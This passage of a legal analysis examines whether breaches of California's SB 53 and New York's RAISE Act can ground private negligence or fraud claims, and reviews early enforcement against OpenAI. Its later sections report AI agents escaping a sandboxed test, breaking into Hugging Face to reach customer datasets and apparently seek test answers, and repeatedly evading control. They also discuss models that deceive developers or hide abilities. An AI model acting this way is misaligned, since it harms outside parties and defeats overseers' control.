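The California Supreme Court applied a similar distinction to the Unfair Competition Law in *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013). A policyholder alleged that her insurer had falsely advertised prompt payment. The insurer argued that the suit evaded *Moradi-Shalal* because the conduct would also violate the Unfair Practices Act. The court let the claim proceed because false advertising was independently unlawful, but it would not have allowed a claim based only on the Unfair Practices Act. The hospital's negligence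 and fraud claims resemble Zhang's because the conduct behind them would be wrongful even without SB 53.

The California attorney general doesn't treat SB 53 as the only law on AI developers' safety failures. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute in its caption and alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. This makes it harder to describe SB 53's penalty section as a complete system for dealing with broken safety promises, though it doesn't prove that private plaintiffs can rely on other laws too.

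### The experience with health privacy

Courts have addressed this question most often under HIPAA, the 1996 federal law whose rules protect medical records. The federal health department can impose penalties for violations, and state attorneys general have been able to sue since 2009. Patients have no private right of action, but they have used HIPAA's rules in ordinary tort cases, with mixed results.

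In *Byrne v. Avery Center for Obstetrics and Gynecology*, Emily Byrne had told her doctors' office not to release her records to a former partner. He later brought a paternity case, and the office received a subpoena. The office mailed her medical file to the court, where he could read it, without contesting the subpoena or telling Byrne. She alleged that he then harassed and threatened her. The trial judge dismissed her negligence claims on the ground that HIPAA gave her no right to sue.

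The Connecticut Supreme Court reversed in 2014. Byrne was not suing under HIPAA, and the federal health department had written that private suits under state law didn't conflict with HIPAA's penalties. The court held that HIPAA could inform the standard of care to the extent that Connecticut's healthcare providers commonly followed its procedures.

When the case went back to the trial court, the judge still ruled against Byrne because Connecticut had never recognized a tort for a doctor's disclosure of confidential records. In 2018 the state's supreme court recognized one, basing it on the relationship between doctor and patient. HIPAA could help show what a careful office would have done with the subpoena, but the duty to keep her records confidential had to come from the common law.

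Other courts have reached similar results. A North Carolina appeals court allowed HIPAA as evidence of the standard of care in 2006, in a case about a psychiatrist who had let an office manager use his access code. The Arizona Supreme Court did the same in 2021, after a pharmacy employee told a customer's ex-wife about his prescription.

An Ohio appeals court disagreed in *Sheldon v. Kettering Health Network* (2015). A hospital administrator had looked at his wife's records, and she sued the hospital network for failing to stop him. The court thought that using HIPAA as a standard of care would in effect allow the private suit that Congress had withheld. That reasoning is almost identical to the developer's third premise, and the court applied it to ordinary negligence as well as negligence per se.

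The Ohio court's concern was reasonable, because the patient gets much of what a private right of action would provide if a jury must follow HIPAA's rules in deciding whether the network was careless. But she would still have to prove a duty, a causal link and a loss, none of which a regulator has to prove to obtain a penalty. Excluding the rules entirely could also mislead a jury, since healthcare providers organize much of their work around them.

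A Kentucky appeals court also rejected negligence per se under HIPAA in *Young v. Carran* (2008), because Kentucky's negligence per se statute covers only violations of Kentucky law. That reasoning wouldn't help an AI developer, because SB 53 is a California statute and California's section 669 covers both federal and state law.

*Byrne* isn't a perfect comparison for the hospital, because doctors have an established relationship with their patients and HIPAA's rules are the same for every provider, while a framework is one company's document. Still, if most large developers promised a network test in their frameworks, the hospital could present those frameworks together as evidence of common practice, which is close to how the Connecticut court expected Byrne to use HIPAA.

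### What a missing private right means in federal court

Two U.S. Supreme Court decisions are indirectly relevant to the argument. Both were about whether a state-law claim that involves federal law belongs in federal court.

In *Merrell Dow v. Thompson* (1986), families alleged that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. One of their negligence theories was that the company had broken federal labeling law. Everyone assumed the labeling law created no private right of action. The court concluded, five to four, that Congress's decision not to create one was a reason to keep the case out of federal court. The ruling left the families free to pursue the labeling theory in state court.

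In *Grable v. Darue* (2005), a company whose land the tax authorities had seized sued the buyer, claiming that the notice of seizure had been defective under federal law. The Supreme Court let the state-law claim proceed in federal court even though federal law gave the company no right to sue the buyer. It held that the lack of a private right of action was relevant to federal jurisdiction but not decisive. It also noted, quoting the third Restatement, that state courts commonly treat violations of federal law as negligence per se. The justices are unlikely to have described this practice so casually if they thought the lack of a private right made it improper.

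### Three degrees of use

"Rests on a violation" in the developer's third premise could describe very different uses of SB 53.

| Use of the violation | What the hospital asks for | What it must still prove about carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| As breach | An instruction that the violation establishes or presumes a lack of care | Nothing more, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| As evidence | Permission for the jury to weigh the violation with everything else | That a reasonable developer would have acted differently |
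| As background | Permission to present the facts and documents behind the violation | The same, without arguing that the developer broke SB 53 |

#### The violation as breach

The developer's argument is strongest here, because the violation replaces the jury's own judgment about reasonable care. A recent traffic case, *Drury v. Ryan*, shows how much this can matter. As Horvitz & Levy's *Negligence per se instruction required* (2025) explains, a driver turned left across three lanes and collided with the plaintiff. The trial judge told the jury about the right-of-way law but refused to instruct it on negligence per se, and the jury found that the driver wasn't negligent. A California appeals court reversed so that the plaintiff could have a jury that knew the legal effect of the violation.

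Even so, the presumption isn't a separate claim. Trellis' *What Is Negligence Per Se in California?* quotes *Johnson v. Honeywell* (2009), which describes it as an evidentiary presumption within a negligence case. Under section 669, the developer could also rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a person of ordinary prudence who wanted to comply would have done, for example by replacing the promised test with a more demanding one.

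#### The violation as evidence

When the hospital uses the violation only as evidence, a jury can find that the developer violated SB 53 but still took reasonable care. It is hard to call this use enforcement, since the violation may have no consequences.

In California, the hospital might not need the statute. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal crash with a police car, the California Supreme Court held that an organization's own safety rules can be evidence of what due care requires. A framework is a document of this kind, so it would be admissible even if SB 53 didn't exist. To exclude it, the developer would have to argue that the framework became inadmissible when the state began to require it.

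New York courts give less weight to a company's own rules. The state's highest court has held that breaking an internal rule isn't evidence of negligence when the rule demands more than reasonable care, so a developer there could argue that its framework was unusually cautious. Violating a New York statute that imposes a specific duty is negligence per se, while violating a regulation is usually only some evidence of negligence. If the new office in the Department of Financial Services added requirements by regulation, breaking them would therefore carry less weight than breaking the statute. New York's courts have considered the broader argument, that attorney-general-only enforcement bars tort claims, under the Martin Act, the state's securities law.

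#### The violation as background

Without mentioning SB 53, the hospital could also use the framework to show that the developer knew its model might break into networks, and the release records to show that nobody checked. To exclude this evidence, the developer would have to turn exclusive enforcement into a rule barring all evidence connected with a violation.

Legislatures can bar the use of particular documents in suits for damages. A federal statute does this for National Transportation Safety Board accident reports. SB 53 has no similar ban on using a framework, a published report or a company's internal records in court.

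### What plaintiffs have pleaded so far

By early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on whether a violation of SB 53 can support a tort claim, and no known complaint included such a claim. The closest example involves medical licensing laws. In June 2026, Michael Lines sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his religious delusions and a suicide attempt. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, filed on his behalf, includes a negligence count based on two California statutes, one forbidding the practice of medicine without a license and the other forbidding AI systems to imply that their advice comes from a licensed professional.

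The second statute has an administrative enforcement clause, so Lines's lawyers anticipated the argument that the clause rules out tort use. They wrote that section 669 "operates independently of whether the underlying statute confers a private right of action". That is a fair statement of the rule in *Sierra-Bay*, but their count has a timing problem because the AI statute took effect in January 2026, about nine months after the suicide attempt. They also pleaded the medical licensing law separately, which avoids this problem.

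Another plaintiff has relied on a company's own rules without a safety statute. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) was filed for a woman whose former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to stalk her. It states that OpenAI's automated system had deactivated his account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and that staff restored it the next day. Her lawyers cite OpenAI's usage policies against harassment to help show that OpenAI was careless. The hospital could use a framework in much the same way.

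Other private plaintiffs have sued without relying on tort law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other advocacy groups, seeks an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. An injunction would suit groups that want to change how developers behave.

### Three ways to plead the hospital's case

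#### The unfiled report

Suppose that a month before the attack, the same model had deceived its developer in a way that SB 53 required the developer to report, and the developer hadn't reported it. The hospital alleges that a timely report would have led to a warning.

The bar argument is strongest against this dependent claim, which wouldn't exist without SB 53. A California appeals court rejected a similar claim in *Das v. Bank of America* (2010). A daughter had based a negligence claim on the bank's alleged failure to report suspected financial abuse of her elderly father, which state law required it to report. That law let only government lawyers seek its civil penalty, in wording much like SB 53's.

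Unlike SB 53, the law in *Das* expressly barred anyone except public lawyers from suing under the reporting section and provided that the act didn't expand civil liability. The hospital could argue that California's legislature left both provisions out of SB 53 on purpose. But the hospital still couldn't point to an independent duty to file the report, and it would have trouble proving that a confidential report to a state office would have reached a hospital in time.

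A plaintiff would do better to allege that the developer failed to warn its customers about a danger it knew of. Negligence and product liability law already covers failures to warn. Internal emails about whether to report an earlier incident would then help prove what the developer knew.

#### The careless release

The argument that attorney-general-only enforcement bars tort claims is much weaker against the claim over the skipped network test, because negligence law can require reasonable testing without SB 53. The hospital should be able to use the broken promise as evidence. It is uncertain whether the hospital can also get the presumption of carelessness, mainly because of who wrote the standard.

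Traynor justified borrowing statutory standards on the ground that a legislature has "generalized a standard from the experience of the community". But the developer, not the legislature, decided that it should run this network test. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se*, the state's standard jury instruction, quotes a court's statement that even a government agency can't create a duty of care unless the legislature has properly given it that power. A judge might doubt that the legislature meant to let each company write the rule for its own negligence cases.

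The hospital could reply that the legislature made compliance with the framework mandatory, and that states often adopt building and electrical codes written by private organizations. But everyone must follow the same electrical code, while only a developer that had promised the network test would face the presumption for skipping it. That seems a good reason for a court to treat the broken promise as evidence and leave the rest to the jury.

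#### The false statement

The hospital's fraud claim concerns a published report that the developer had run the test, and it doesn't depend on SB 53. Section 669 wouldn't add much to the claim, because it presumes only a lack of care, and fraud requires more than that. Sparks noted a scholar's view that the presumption shouldn't apply where the comparable tort is one like fraud, but didn't decide the point.

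The statute would mostly provide background. The developer might claim that it wrote the report for regulators and never meant customers to rely on it. The hospital could answer that SB 53 required the developer to publish the report on its website, where customers could be expected to read it.

The attorney general's exclusive power to enforce SB 53 is a poor defense to a fraud claim. If courts accepted it, a company would risk less by lying in a state-required safety report than by lying in an advertisement. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith creates no real conflict with fraud law, because a developer that qualified for it wouldn't have committed fraud.

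## New York's precedent: the Martin Act

No court has applied the RAISE Act yet, but New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, has decided how attorney-general enforcement affects private lawsuits under an older law, the Martin Act of 1921. That act forbids fraud in the sale of stocks, bonds and other securities. At first it mainly let the attorney general seek injunctions. The legislature later added criminal prosecution without proof of intent, rules for selling condominiums and cooperative apartments, and restitution for defrauded investors.

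The attorney general can win a Martin Act case without proving that the seller meant to deceive or that any investor relied on the seller's statements, as Simpson Thacher's *Three Year Statute of Limitations Applies to Martin Act Claims* (2018) explains. An investor who sues for ordinary fraud must prove both. Investors therefore had good reason to prefer suing under the act, but it doesn't mention private suits.

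### No right to sue under the act

In December 1983, the food company CPC International bought a pasta maker, C.F. Mueller, from McKesson. CPC later alleged that Mueller's executives had predicted a sharp fall in profits, and that the sellers had then invented better figures to raise the price. It sued under the Martin Act and for common-law fraud, claiming it had overpaid by $61.3 million.

In *CPC International Inc. v. McKesson* (Hancock, 1987), a majority of the court found no implied private right to sue under the act. The majority thought the legislature had wanted the attorney general to step in at the first sign of fraud, and that private suits didn't fit this system. Judge Hancock, who wrote the court's opinion, and one colleague disagreed on this point. They thought private suits would help serve the act's main purpose of deterring fraud and protecting investors. All the judges saw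 reasons for the legislature to consider creating a private right to sue, since every other state except Rhode Island had one.

CPC could still pursue its fraud claim against the bank Morgan Stanley, which had advised McKesson, and against people who had allegedly helped prepare the figures. The same false projections could therefore support both a Martin Act case by the attorney general and a private fraud case. Four years later, in *Vermeer Owners, Inc. v. Guterman*, the New York Court of Appeals applied the rule against direct suits to the act's real estate provisions as well.

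### The years when negligence claims failed

Some lower courts read the 1987 decision much more broadly, allowing investors to sue for fraud but dismissing claims for negligence and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in the interest of a person whose money one manages).

Judge Graffeo later described these courts' reasoning in *Assured Guar. (UK) Ltd. v J.P. Morgan Inv. Mgt. Inc* (2011). Fraud requires proof of intent to deceive, but the Martin Act and negligence don't, so a private negligence suit over securities looked to these courts like a Martin Act case brought without the attorney general. Adam Leitman Bailey, P.C.'s *Offering Plan Certifications and the Evolution of Sponsor Liability* reports that in 1995 a state appeals court warned that it would not let private plaintiffs use "artful pleading" to bring claims that belonged to the attorney general. Bloomberg Law's *Interpreting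 Preemption Under New York's Martin Act* describes how the broad view came to prevail among federal trial judges in the Southern District of New York, which includes Manhattan.

The result was odd, because an investor could sue an adviser for lying but not for carelessness. The same reasoning would greatly help an AI developer. A court that applied it to the RAISE Act would let the hospital sue over a lie in a safety report but would dismiss its negligence claim over the skipped test.

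### The leaking penthouse

A company called Kerusa bought a penthouse and several smaller units at 515 Park Avenue in Manhattan for $13.3 million, then spent $8 million finishing the penthouse. It later complained of leaks, mold and failing building systems.

Under the Martin Act, the company that sells a new condominium building, known as the sponsor, must file an offering plan with the attorney general and update it when important facts change. In each update, the sponsor of 515 Park Avenue stated that it had listed every material change. Kerusa alleged that the sponsor knew about flooding, frozen pipes and holes in the concrete, and committed fraud by leaving them out.

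In *Kerusa Co. LLC v W10Z/515 Real Estate Ltd. Partnership*, Judge Read (2009) wrote for a unanimous court that Kerusa had no fraud claim, even though it had alleged every element of fraud, including a knowing falsehood and its own reliance. At common law, a New York property seller who deals at arm's length with a buyer doesn't have to volunteer a building's defects. Only the Martin Act and its regulations required the sponsor to disclose them in updates to its offering plan, so accepting the claim would have created "a backdoor private cause of action".

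The common law does forbid sellers from actively hiding defects. Kerusa might have had a claim if the sponsor had, for example, painted over water damage to hide it from buyers, but Kerusa alleged nothing like that.

The hospital could have trouble because the court treated the case as one about omissions, even though the sponsor had expressly stated that its updates were complete. The court did so because the regulations required that statement. In a footnote, Read left open whether a buyer could sue for fraud if a sponsor misstated a specific fact that the law required it to disclose.

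### The end of the broad rule

By 2010, the lower courts were divided. In cases about funds that had invested with Bernard Madoff, who ran an investment fraud, one federal judge in Manhattan held that the Martin Act displaced the investors' non-fraud claims, and another held that it didn't. Two state appeals courts also held that year that the Act didn't displace such claims.

The Court of Appeals settled the matter in 2011. J.P. Morgan had managed investments for Orkney Re II, whose obligations Assured Guaranty had guaranteed. Assured alleged that J.P. Morgan had put too much of Orkney's money into risky securities, such as subprime mortgage investments, and had favored another client's interests. Orkney lost heavily and Assured had to pay. A trial judge dismissed Assured's claims for gross negligence and breach of fiduciary duty as inconsistent with the attorney general's exclusive power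 to enforce the Martin Act.

The Court of Appeals allowed both claims, without dissent. Graffeo began by presuming that a new statutory remedy adds to common-law remedies unless the legislature makes it exclusive. A court needs clear and specific evidence of legislative intent to conclude that a statute overrides the common law, and J.P. Morgan could find none in the Martin Act's text or history. The original 1921 act gave the attorney general little more than the power to seek injunctions, which made it especially hard to believe that legislators had meant to abolish investors' claims for damages.

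J.P. Morgan argued that the court had already decided the question in CPC and Kerusa. But in CPC, the court had only refused to create a new right to sue, and had let an ordinary fraud claim continue. In Kerusa, it had dismissed a claim that came entirely from the statute.

The bank also argued that private suits would interfere with the attorney general's exclusive power. The attorney general disagreed and supported Assured. Graffeo accepted that public and private suits both served to fight securities fraud. She quoted a federal judge from one of the Madoff cases, who wrote that displacing private claims would leave the marketplace "less protected than it was before" the act. At least in New York, this is a strong answer to the developer's argument that a negligence suit takes over the attorney general's job.

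### Dependent and independent claims

The 2011 decision set out the test that New York courts now use. A private plaintiff can't bring a common-law claim that is "predicated solely on a violation" of the Martin Act or its regulations and that would not exist without the act. A claim that exists independently of the act survives even if the same conduct also violates the act, because "mere overlap" isn't enough to defeat it.

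Kerusa's claim fails because only the Martin Act required the sponsor to disclose the leaks. Assured's claims survive because J.P. Morgan had to manage the money with care and loyalty even without the act.

The table applies the test to four claims that the hospital might bring after the RAISE Act takes effect.

| What the hospital alleges | Would the claim exist without the RAISE Act? | Likely result |
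|---|---|---|
| **Omission of a required disclosure:** the developer's report left out the summary of its risk assessments | No, unless the developer had another duty to speak or actively hid the danger | Fails, as Kerusa's claim did |
| **False safety statement:** the report stated that the developer had run the network test | Yes, if the hospital relied on the statement and can prove the other elements of fraud | Probably survives, but the court left this question open in 2009 |
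| **Careless testing:** a reasonable developer would have tested the model before releasing it | Yes, if negligence law gives the developer a duty to the hospital | The RAISE Act doesn't displace the claim, so the argument moves to duty |
| **Failure to warn:** the developer knew that its model was breaking into networks and didn't tell customers | Yes, if tort law requires such a warning | Probably survives for a customer, but a claim that the developer failed to report to the state would fail |

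The arguments about the false statement are the most evenly balanced. The developer would point out that the RAISE Act required the report, just as the Martin Act regulations required the sponsor's updates. The hospital would answer that the sponsor had only vouched that its updates were complete, using wording the regulations required, while the developer made a specific false claim about a test. The developer's claim is closer to the invented profit figures in the CPC case.

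The hospital is helped by *The Board of Managers of 280 St. Marks Avenue Condominium vs. Escorial* (2025), in which a New York trial judge distinguished affirmative misrepresentations from omissions in an offering plan and noted that the Martin Act doesn't bar every private fraud claim. The hospital's claim would be safer still if the developer had repeated the false statement in a sales presentation, which the RAISE Act doesn't require.

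The test doesn't settle whether the hospital can use a RAISE Act violation to prove negligence. Assured didn't need a Martin Act violation to show that J.P. Morgan had been careless, so the court had no reason to discuss negligence per se. If the broken framework were the hospital's only evidence of carelessness, the defendant could argue that the claim rested "solely" on a violation. The hospital would therefore do better to also offer evidence unrelated to the act, such as engineers' warnings before the release or the tests that other companies run.

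### Where the comparison is weak

The Martin Act has no provision on private suits, while the RAISE Act has a clause ruling out a private right of action. A developer would argue that this clause also bars tort claims based on a violation of the RAISE Act.

The difference probably matters less than it seems. In 1987 the Court of Appeals held that the Martin Act had no private right of action either, and the rule against backdoor suits follows from the lack of a private right, whether a court or the legislature denied it. The RAISE Act's clause makes claims that depend on the Act almost certain to fail, but because it only bars the creation of a new right, it is poor evidence that the legislature clearly intended to abolish existing ones.

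The hospital can also rely on the RAISE Act's savings clause, whereas Assured had only a general presumption in favor of the common law.

The Martin Act also lets the attorney general recover money for defrauded investors, so victims may get something even if they can't sue, whereas the RAISE Act lets the attorney general seek only a penalty. Although a judge might think this makes private claims more necessary under the RAISE Act, the Court of Appeals has applied the backdoor rule to a law whose maximum penalty was $300, in a case described below.

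A more useful difference is that some developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to. The legislature acknowledged in its findings in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* that this was already an industry practice among the major developers. If the hospital's developer first promised the network test in 2024, the promise would exist without the RAISE Act, so a claim about it looks more independent than Kerusa's. This argument wouldn't work against a company that published its first framework because the act required one.

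Finally, the plaintiffs in the Martin Act cases had dealings with the defendants or rights under the defendants' contracts. CPC and Kerusa were buyers, and Assured was an express beneficiary of the agreement under which J.P. Morgan managed Orkney's money. The hospital may have had no dealings with the developer. The 2011 decision preserves claims based on duties that already exist at common law, but it doesn't create a duty to the hospital if the developer owes it none.

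### Negligence after data breaches

New York's data-security law is a closer match for the RAISE Act's clause. Section 899-bb of the General Business Law (*Data security protections*, New York State Senate) requires businesses that hold New Yorkers' private information to maintain reasonable safeguards, such as assessing risks in software design and regularly testing important controls. The attorney general can seek injunctions and civil penalties, but nothing in the section "shall create a private right of action".

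Michelle Smahaj sued a debt collector after hackers broke into its database. She also sued CBLPath, a medical laboratory that had sent the collector her information. In *Smahaj v. Retrieval-Masters Creditors Bureau, Inc.*, Judge Ecker (2020) dismissed the claims against the laboratory and held that section 899-bb gave her no right to sue.

But the judge also recognized the basic principle that a business storing confidential information must take reasonable care to protect it. Smahaj's negligence claim failed instead because she hadn't shown an actual or imminent injury, and because the laboratory had no control over the collector's computers and no warning of any specific weakness in them.

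Plaintiffs have done better against the organization that held the data. One of the state's regional appeals courts allowed a claim that medical corporations had negligently failed to keep patients' records confidential, according to New York Appellate Digest's *A Medical Corporation Can Be Liable in Tort for Failure to Safeguard*. These cases suggest that in New York the hospital would mainly struggle to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, since the attacker used the developer's model but broke into the hospital's network. The hospital could reply that the developer, unlike CBLPath, made and controlled the model that caused the harm.

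Negligence per se claims are less likely to succeed. Smahaj also argued that the laboratory was negligent because it had violated the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on unfair competition, but the judge rejected this claim. *Data Breach Liability in New York* (Brodsky and Lynn 2026) cites the case as an example of courts refusing to base negligence per se on a law that private parties can't enforce.

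If New York courts took that approach to the RAISE Act, the hospital would keep its negligence claim but lose its easiest way to prove carelessness. That loss would matter more than it does in a data-breach case. Section 899-bb mostly restates the ordinary duty of reasonable care, so a data-breach victim can argue much the same thing without it, whereas a framework may contain a promise that goes beyond ordinary care. However, *Smahaj* is a trial judge's ruling about a broad federal prohibition, so it is weak authority against New York's usual rule that violating a specific duty in a state statute is negligence per se.

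### Deceptive practices as a way around

*Schlessinger v Valspar Corp*, a 2013 Court of Appeals opinion by Judge Read, limits how far the hospital could also use a RAISE Act violation to support a claim under section 349, the state's deceptive-practices law.

Lori Schlessinger and Brenda Pianko bought furniture from a store, Fortunoff, along with five-year protection plans from Valspar. If the store closed, the plans let Valspar refund the price of the plan instead of repairing the furniture. Fortunoff went bankrupt, and when Pianko made a claim for a damaged table, Valspar refunded the $100 she had paid for her plan. The court assumed that this term violated section 395-a, which forbids companies from ending such agreements early. Government lawyers can seek a penalty of up to $300 for a violation, but customers can't sue.

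The buyers argued that Valspar deceived them by including an illegal term in the contract as if it were valid. All six judges rejected this theory. Breaking the law without admitting it isn't automatically "deceptive"; otherwise, section 349 would cover almost everything businesses do wrong to consumers. The court distinguished earlier cases about gift cards with restrictions in small type, because small type can itself mislead people.

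The court also rejected Pianko's contract claim, comparing it to Kerusa's fraud claim, because Valspar had done what the contract allowed and only the statute made the term unlawful. Judge Smith dissented on this point, and no other judge joined him. He thought Kerusa's case depended on the Martin Act's elaborate regulatory system, which section 395-a lacked, and objected that merchants could now ignore the law whenever the attorney general didn't sue. His criticism is fair and applies equally to the RAISE Act.

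The hospital therefore can't win under section 349 merely by proving that the developer skipped a promised test. It must prove that the developer made a misleading statement, such as a claim on a product page that it had tested every model for hacking ability.

In 2025 the legislature extended section 349 to unfair and abusive practices, but an amendment of March 27, 2026 limited private plaintiffs to claims for deception. As Hinshaw explains, the amendment did this by adding the word "deceptive" before "practice" throughout the provision on private suits.

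This matters because "unfair" describes the skipped test better than "deceptive" does. Under the amended law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The hospital could hardly have avoided a danger it didn't know about, but only the attorney general can bring an unfairness claim. Even the attorney general might struggle to bring one over the hospital's loss, because the amendment removed wording that would have counted injuries to people and organizations other than consumers.

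## Attorney-general enforcement in practice

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. By early December, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had apparently not asked a court for any penalties under it. In that time, a watchdog group twice accused OpenAI of breaking the act, and OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company. Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack, but mainly or entirely under older, more general laws. New York's and Illinois's acts don't take effect until January 2027, so only California has an enforcement record so far.

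### The first accusation against OpenAI

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety policy. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the framework required special safeguards for such models, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that the rating triggered this commitment and said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without the safeguards.

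The accusation therefore concerned the duty to follow one's own framework.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release.

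A court would have to decide what the framework meant and whether the model had long-range autonomy. It could answer the first question largely by reading the document. If OpenAI had honestly misread the framework, that would still be a violation, though the penalty would presumably be lower. The second question is harder because OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. The attorney general could demand the internal results for the newer model, which the Midas Project could not do.

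Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office does not appear to have announced any finding since, so the accusation remains plausible but unproven.

### The missing risk tiers

In May, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirements. In it the company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI would assign each model a tier from one to three in every category and choose safeguards based on the tier.

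The Midas Project looked for those tiers and found none. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI assigned no tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

This accusation is stronger than the first because anyone can check it by reading the reports. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulatory requirements. It had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework and given Astra that framework's highest cybersecurity rating, "critical".

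OpenAI's defense seems to depend on reading the newer document as a description of its practices that makes no separate promises. That reading is hard to reconcile with a commitment to give every model four tiers. The older framework also can't fill the whole gap, since according to the Midas Project it has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI might say that it assigned the tiers privately. But SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a model, so OpenAI would then have to explain why the published reports left the tiers out.

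The maximum penalty again depends on how a court counts violations. If each release were one violation, the three releases would carry a maximum of $3 million. If each missing tier were one, there would be 12 violations and a maximum of $12 million.

The Midas Project can't ask a court for any of this. It can publish its evidence and hope that Bonta acts. It might sue under the Unfair Competition Law, since the California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organization can count staff time diverted to fighting a threat to its mission as lost money or property. But it would face the objection that it was using that law to enforce a duty only the attorney general may enforce. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs sued under the Unfair Competition Law on November 12, and their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general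 of New Jersey.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's account of the state's complaint. Hugging Face said the agents reached five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

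In the attack, as in the hospital example, a developer's agents harmed an outside organization, and the harm was far smaller than a catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

The definition of a critical safety incident supports that conclusion. Loss of control counts only if someone is hurt, and nobody was. The damage also fell far short of a catastrophe. The remaining category covers models that deceive their own developer. Agents that escape a test environment have got around a control, but they may not have deceived anyone. Deception also doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out. OpenAI designed its evaluation to test hacking, so it's debatable whether that exclusion would apply.

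Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts similar to OpenAI's within days, and none of the incidents triggered the act's disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). The public learned about them because the companies disclosed them voluntarily.

### Proposals to lower the threshold

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that the narrower law was a mistake and that Governor Newsom should have signed the original bill. He has a point about reporting, because SB 1047 would have required a developer to tell the attorney general within 72 hours about incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if they caused no injury. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack didn't increase the risk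 of a much larger disaster, but that would have been hard to argue after hundreds of agents broke into another company.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on August 21 it asked California to strengthen it. Constantin describes three changes:

- the act would reach frontier models that are still in training or evaluation
- developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information
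- developers would have to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models can't get around internal controls

The Hugging Face attack would probably qualify under that definition, since the agents reached customers' datasets. The hospital attack might not qualify if the agent disabled the computers without reading any files, because it would have bypassed the hospital's security controls without accessing confidential information. If the legislature wants such attacks reported, the definition should cover damage to computer systems as well as the loss of confidential information.

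None of the three changes concerns who may enforce the act or how much a developer pays. They came ten days before the end of the legislative session, and no amendment appears to have passed. The new legislature first meets on December 7.

### California's suit

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. On September 30 he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, and his office said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office sued on November 16, about four months after the attack, which is quick for a case of this size.

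The suit names the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, and OpenAI Group PBC, its main business. It also names 100 unidentified "Does", which lets the state add defendants later.

#### Unfair competition

The first claim is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how it tested experimental models. In its complaint, the California Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested these models under strict control and constant oversight. The state says OpenAI instead deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

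According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. We can't judge from the number alone how dangerous the undisclosed incidents were, since an agent can escape its limits without doing harm. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of them, but disclosing only some failures can still mislead people about how often they happen.

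The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalty for 80 incidents and two defendants would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Counting misleading statements could lead to a far larger penalty. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of hundreds of thousands of violations. Because OpenAI has so many users, the counting method could matter more than anything else in the penalty phase.

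#### Public nuisance

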